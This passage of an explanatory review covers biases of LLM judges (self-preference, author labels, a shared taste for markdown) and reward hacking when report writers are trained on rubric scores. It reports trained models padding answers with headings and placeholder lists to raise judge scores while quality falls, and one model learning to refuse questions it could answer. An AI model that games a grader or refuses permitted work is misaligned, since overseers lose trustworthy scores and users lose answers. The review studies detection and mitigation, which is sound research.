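Dubois and colleagues' results illustrate the second requirement. Mistral Large's win rate against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% with itself as the judge, a rise of 12.8 points. But the win rates of the three other models also rose by an average of about 7 points when Mistral Large was the judge, so only about 6 of the 12.8 points are specific to its own answers. The 7-point rise could come from Mistral Large overrating weaker models or from GPT-4 Turbo overrating its own answers in the baseline.

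*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to separate such effects. It compares judges' scores with human scores of the same texts to estimate how much extra credit a judge gives to its own answers and to those of its model family. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but adding a term for length barely changed the estimates of self-preference. GPT and Claude models still favoured their own families substantially when the average score from judges outside the family replaced the human scores.

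Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Its bias is

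β = *own* − *baseline*,

where *own* is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. For the baseline, the model judged pairs of answers by other models. One answer in each pair was designated as the target, and *baseline* is the share of pairs in which the model chose the target both times.

| Judge | Own | Baseline | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
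| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Self-preference was common but far from universal. Thirteen of the twenty models chose the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

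Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove a judge's general tastes in style and length, but it can't do this fully. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose choices change with the order. But if LongCat favors bullet points in anyone's answers and also uses them often in its own, it would score high on β without any preference for itself as the author. Having other judges compare the same pairs would help, because if they also preferred LongCat's answers, authorship would be an unlikely explanation.

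The quality matching is also imperfect. The automatic classification of answers as equal or unequal matched three human experts' groupings 79.8% of the time on pairs chosen to be difficult.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues made the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. In four models with high bias, β fell by 31.5% on average. Much of this came from LongCat, where β fell by 69.9%. The average fall for the other three works out at between 10% and 19%, depending on how the 31.5% was calculated. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before making a single overall choice sometimes increased the bias slightly.

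Two studies found almost no self-preference when judges scored answers one at a time. In Lin's exam experiment, judges from each model family gave the two families' answers scores that differed by at most 1.2% of full marks. These judges had a rubric that usually included the official answer, which left less room for their own preferences to affect the scores. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) tested generated reports on online public opinion. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own reports by 0.03 points and GPT-4o marked its own down by 0.02, where average scores were around 4. This is the most relevant result for report evaluation, but it covers only two older models and one kind of report.

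### Telling the judge who wrote it

A judge may also react to being told who wrote a text, whether or not the claim is true. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements, such as a character or an event, from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored these sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

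Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Much of this difference reflected quality, since other judges also rated some of these sets highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave most sets one of two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

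The researchers then paired sets that had received similar scores and showed them to judges one at a time. They labelled each set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label. The set's true author made no detectable difference, so judges favoured even another model's work when it was labelled as their own.

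Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both labels, but more when the label named another model.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals that the ten models had written. To reduce differences in style, they first had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite all the proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, novelty scores by 0.244 and excitement scores by 0.206. It lowered feasibility scores by 0.116 and had no clear effect on scores for expected effectiveness.

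An effect of 0.2 points is small for a single proposal, but it could matter on a close leaderboard. In the earlier worked example of RACE, raising the target's total from 8.0 to 8.2 would raise its final score from 48.8 to 49.4. This 0.6-point increase is twice the gap of 0.30 points that the LongCat team measured between its system and ChatGPT's. The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the label effect under RACE.

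### Other families, panels and hidden authorship

A judge can't favour its own text if another developer's model wrote the report, so changing the judge can test a suspicious ranking. For instance, Gemini still ranked above OpenAI's product on DeepResearch Bench after an OpenAI model became the judge. But models from different developers may still favour the same kinds of writing.

Soumik showed five judges the same content in plain prose and with markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the judges, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral, at +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

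A panel that votes can make a shared preference stronger. Suppose each of three judges chooses the markdown version on 85% of pairs with equal content, and their remaining choices are independent. The majority then chooses markdown on

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94,

or 94% of pairs. Averaging the judges' scores wouldn't increase the preference in this way, but it wouldn't remove it either. Panels help with errors that differ from judge to judge, and the nine judges in Kohli's experiment were worth only about two independent votes because their errors overlapped so much.

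High agreement within a panel of judges doesn't rule out a bias they all share. In Lin's experiment, reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six, so the four extra judges did not improve even consistency.

Contreras makes the same argument about panels and offers some evidence for a bias that judges share. Models filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and their descriptions of how responsive they were to users correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their actual responses, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the association with the judges' ratings. The judges and the models may therefore share an idea of responsiveness that people don't. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single test (*p* = 0.04) on 25 models, for one of five qualities.

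Comparing a panel's judgments with people's on the same reports is the direct way to detect a bias its judges share. LitReview Arena did this and found that Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with each other more often than Qwen agreed with the experts.

Hiding authorship takes almost no effort and should prevent the label effect. Evaluators would need to remove any mention of the product or model from both the report and the prompt. Systems that ask a model to criticise and improve its own draft should also avoid telling it that the draft is its own.

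A judge may still recognise a report's style after names are removed. Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test can't show whether hiding authorship is enough for ordinary text, because its story elements had the same wording whichever model chose them. Having one model rewrite every report would make the styles more alike, but it could also introduce errors or give all the reports a style that one judge family prefers.

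Most of the clearest effects come from short material. The filler and markdown tests used short answers, as did Yang and colleagues' measurements of self-preference and its reduction. The larger label effect comes from lists of 20 sentences. The smaller one comes from research proposals, which are closer to reports but don't require a judge to read thousands of words of cited findings. None of these effects has been shown on long research reports. Evaluators could test the label effect without human ratings by scoring each report they already have twice, with a different label each time.

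## Training report writers on a judge's score

Developers also use judge scores to train the systems that write reports. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several reports on the same question, a judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to write reports like the higher-scoring ones. Over many rounds, this pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards, including anything the judge rewards by mistake.

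*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. If the score is used only for measurement, a bias that affects all reports equally doesn't change their ranking. In training, however, the writer can raise its score either by improving its reports or by exploiting the bias, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises because of bias while true quality stalls or falls.

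### An example with ten topics

Suppose a rubric for the heat-wave question gives one point for discussing each of ten topics, such as cooling centres and tree cover. This may work reasonably well as a measurement, because systems that do more research tend to cover more topics. A developer then uses the rubric to train a writer whose reports are always 1,800 words long. Suppose also that the city needs at least 300 words on a topic, with costs and evidence, before it can act on the advice. The writer produces four reports:

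| Topics mentioned | Words per topic | Rubric score (%) | Difference from average | Topics the city can act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 450 | 40 | −30 | 4 |
| 6 | 300 | 60 | −10 | 6 |
| 8 | 225 | 80 | +10 | 0 |
| 10 | 180 | 100 | +30 | 0 |

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average from each report's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes reports with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Here, the two reports that are useless to the city become more likely. Once every report mentions all ten topics, they all score 100%, so the rubric doesn't push the writer back towards covering fewer topics in more depth.

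A penalty might not fix this. If the rubric took off two points for listing measures without explaining them, the ten-topic report would still get eight points, against six for the best report.

### Learning to write rubrics from human preferences

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each question, then used its rubrics to train a report writer. People only had to choose between reports, which is much quicker than writing criteria.

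The researchers generated 5,651 questions and had several language models write reports on them. They kept the two best reports for each question, so most pairs were probably fairly close in quality. At least three experts, from a pool of 16 with master's degrees or higher, compared each pair, and the majority decided the winner. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

The rubric generator is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. It writes eight candidate rubrics from the question alone, and a larger model, Qwen3-235B, uses each one to score both reports. A rubric's reward is the sum of three parts:

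- **Preference:** +1 if the rubric gives the experts' preferred report a higher score, and −1 if it doesn't.
- **Quality:** 0 to 4 points from a judge that assesses the rubric itself, for instance on whether it covers the question.
- **Format:** −1 if a program can't read the rubric, and 0 otherwise.

Two rubrics can differ by up to four points on the quality part but only two on the preference part, so a rubric that looks sensible could outscore one that ranks the reports correctly. In practice, the preference part contributed more. The table shows how often each rubric ranked the preferred report higher on about 570 pairs held out from training.

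| Source of the rubric | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People, one general rubric for all questions | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B without training | 58.5 |
| The same model, trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for quality only | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for preference only | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with the full reward | 65.7 |

The full reward beat GPT-5's rubrics by about 28 pairs, but it beat the preference reward alone by only five, which could be noise.

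Lv and colleagues' generator still has considerable room to improve, although they conclude that it closes most of the gap to the experts' 71.4% agreement, which they call a practical upper bound. As in earlier studies, agreement between people isn't an upper limit. The test uses the majority verdict, which individual experts matched about 86% of the time, counting their own votes. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and two of the three were in the majority on the rest.

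### Using the rubrics to train a writer

The writer is the Tongyi DeepResearch agent. For each training question, the generator writes a rubric, the agent produces eight reports, and Qwen3-235B scores them. GRPO then updates the agent. Lv and colleagues compared different sources of rubrics by training the same agent with each and testing it on DeepResearch Bench:

| Rubrics used in training | Overall score |
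|---|---|
| None (no training) | 41.8 |
| General rubric written by people | 42.9 |
| GPT-5's rubrics | 43.4 |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained with the full reward | 49.3 |

On RACE's scale, where 50 means parity with the anchor report, the agent went from about 72% of the anchor's points to 97%. The learned rubrics beat GPT-5's by 5.9 points, a surprisingly large lead given that they were only about five percentage points better at predicting experts' preferences. Repeating the training runs would show how stable this lead is.

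The final evaluation was only partly independent of the training judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the final reports using the benchmark's criteria, so the gain can't come entirely from tricks that work only on Qwen or the learned rubrics. But Qwen and Gemini may both give high scores to features that people don't value, and RACE removes citations and doesn't look up facts. Lv and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained agent's reports.

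### DR Tulu's changing rubrics

A fixed rubric can't anticipate every bad habit that a writer develops during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a small research model of the same name with rubrics that change as the model learns.

Before training, GPT-4.1 reads web search results for each question and writes a set of criteria that stay in use throughout. The search makes the criteria more specific, and therefore harder to satisfy with a passing mention. A language model classified 56% of them as stating a particular fact the report should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without a search.

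At each training step, DR Tulu writes several reports on a question. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds criteria to the rubric. Positive criteria reward strengths or newly found information that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria penalise faults, as some criteria in ResearchRubrics do. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the reports. The system then deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same and keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those on which scores varied most.

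Negative criteria are meant to stop reward hacking, such as copying sources word for word to raise citation precision. A citation judge that rejects too many good citations, as most judges in PwC's test did, could encourage such copying. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. The changing rubric gained a criterion against such code, which became less common than under a fixed rubric.

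The full training raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's deep research product. The changing criteria account for only a modest part of this gain. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, removing them lowered the average by up to two points, although the gap grew as training continued.

GPT-4.1-mini also graded one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, where the score rose by 7.2 points. A Gemini judge graded DeepResearch Bench and ScholarQA-CS2, where scores rose by 6.4 and 16.0 points, so the gains don't seem specific to the training judge. About 70% of the ScholarQA-CS2 gain came from citation precision and recall, which resemble an extra reward that DR Tulu received early in training.

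Training scores were a poor guide to which run would do better on the benchmarks. A version that skipped the earlier training on example research sessions reached a higher training score but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect this happened because the judges and rubrics used in training differed from those used in the benchmarks.

### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

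In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this divergence during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions using rubrics written by doctors. Claude's scores did not affect the training.

Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44, which puts Claude's score near 28% by step 600. On science questions, Claude's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

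Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes favoured the model. It often marked criteria as met when Claude did not, but the reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria.

Claude isn't a perfect measure of quality either. Its curve could bend downwards if it marked down the model's new style more than people do, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves alone can't rule this out. If Claude were only stricter by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower but wouldn't bend downwards.

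In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion.

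Even with the better judge, training made the medical answers worse in some respects. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault.

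The panel's instructions may have increased this contrast. When the panel judged without the rubric, it had to count false claims and mark down padding, which the rubrics largely ignored. The comparison is still good evidence that the rubrics left out important qualities, but human preferences would be a better measure of how much overall quality fell.

### Held-out judges and early stopping

Developers can use a held-out judge, which doesn't contribute to the reward, to decide when to stop training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this helped more than their own remedy, which randomly ignores some of each rubric's criteria at every step so that the writer can't rely on any one of them. The table shows Claude's scores.

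| Criteria ignored | Medical: peak (%) | Medical: steps 400–600 (%) | Science: peak (%) | Science: steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the criteria raised the late science score by seven points, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have raised it by 17. Developers who use a held-out judge to choose when to stop need a different judge for the final evaluation, because they will have selected a version that suits the first one.

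The held-out judge should also come from a different model family than the training judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, and its coverage score rose by five points while its appropriateness score fell by 28. A judge from the training judge's family also detected a decline, but a smaller one. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the same judge on new questions, which can show whether the gains extend beyond the training questions but can't expose the judge's mistakes.

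Using several judges for the reward doesn't remove mistakes they share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges doubted a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse such questions even though it could answer them correctly, and that a panel of judges didn't prevent this.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In each of their four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising to the end, or nearly to the end, even in the runs where the panel's score had already peaked.

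### Better rubrics and human checks

Refreshing a rubric can help when it no longer distinguishes between reports. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the rubric eventually gave full marks to all eight answers to a question in 41.2% of cases. GRPO can't learn from the rubric in these cases, as in the example with ten topics. DR Tulu's method would add criteria on which the answers differ.

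However, concentrating on the criteria that separate answers best can also make results worse. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives those criteria more weight, and Claude's late medical score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% without any remedy. They suggest that the extra weight may fall on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. DR Tulu also keeps the added criteria whose scores vary most, but it writes new ones too, which may protect it from this problem.

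Negative criteria need enough weight to matter. They make up 22% of the items in Lv and colleagues' learned rubrics but only about 12% of the total absolute weight. One sample rubric, for a report on common network failures, gives up to five points for describing several kinds of failure and deducts two for listing them without analysis. A bare list would also miss the points for analysis, so the writer has more reason to explain each failure.

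*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. This could fix loopholes that developers can foresee, but not habits that appear only later.

Periodic human checks are the most direct defence, but there is little evidence for them. In Lv and colleagues' study, experts compared reports written before the rubric-based training began. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, but on answers from older GPT-4 models. Neither study measured how well the judges agree with people on text from a writer trained to raise a judge's score.

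Developers could have experts compare reports from the current writer with reports from an earlier version, without telling them which is which. Lv and colleagues recommended that their experts spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. At that rate, three people would need 50 to 75 hours in total to compare 100 pairs each. If the judge's score had risen since the earlier version but the experts didn't prefer the newer reports, the developers would have good reason to stop training and revise the reward.
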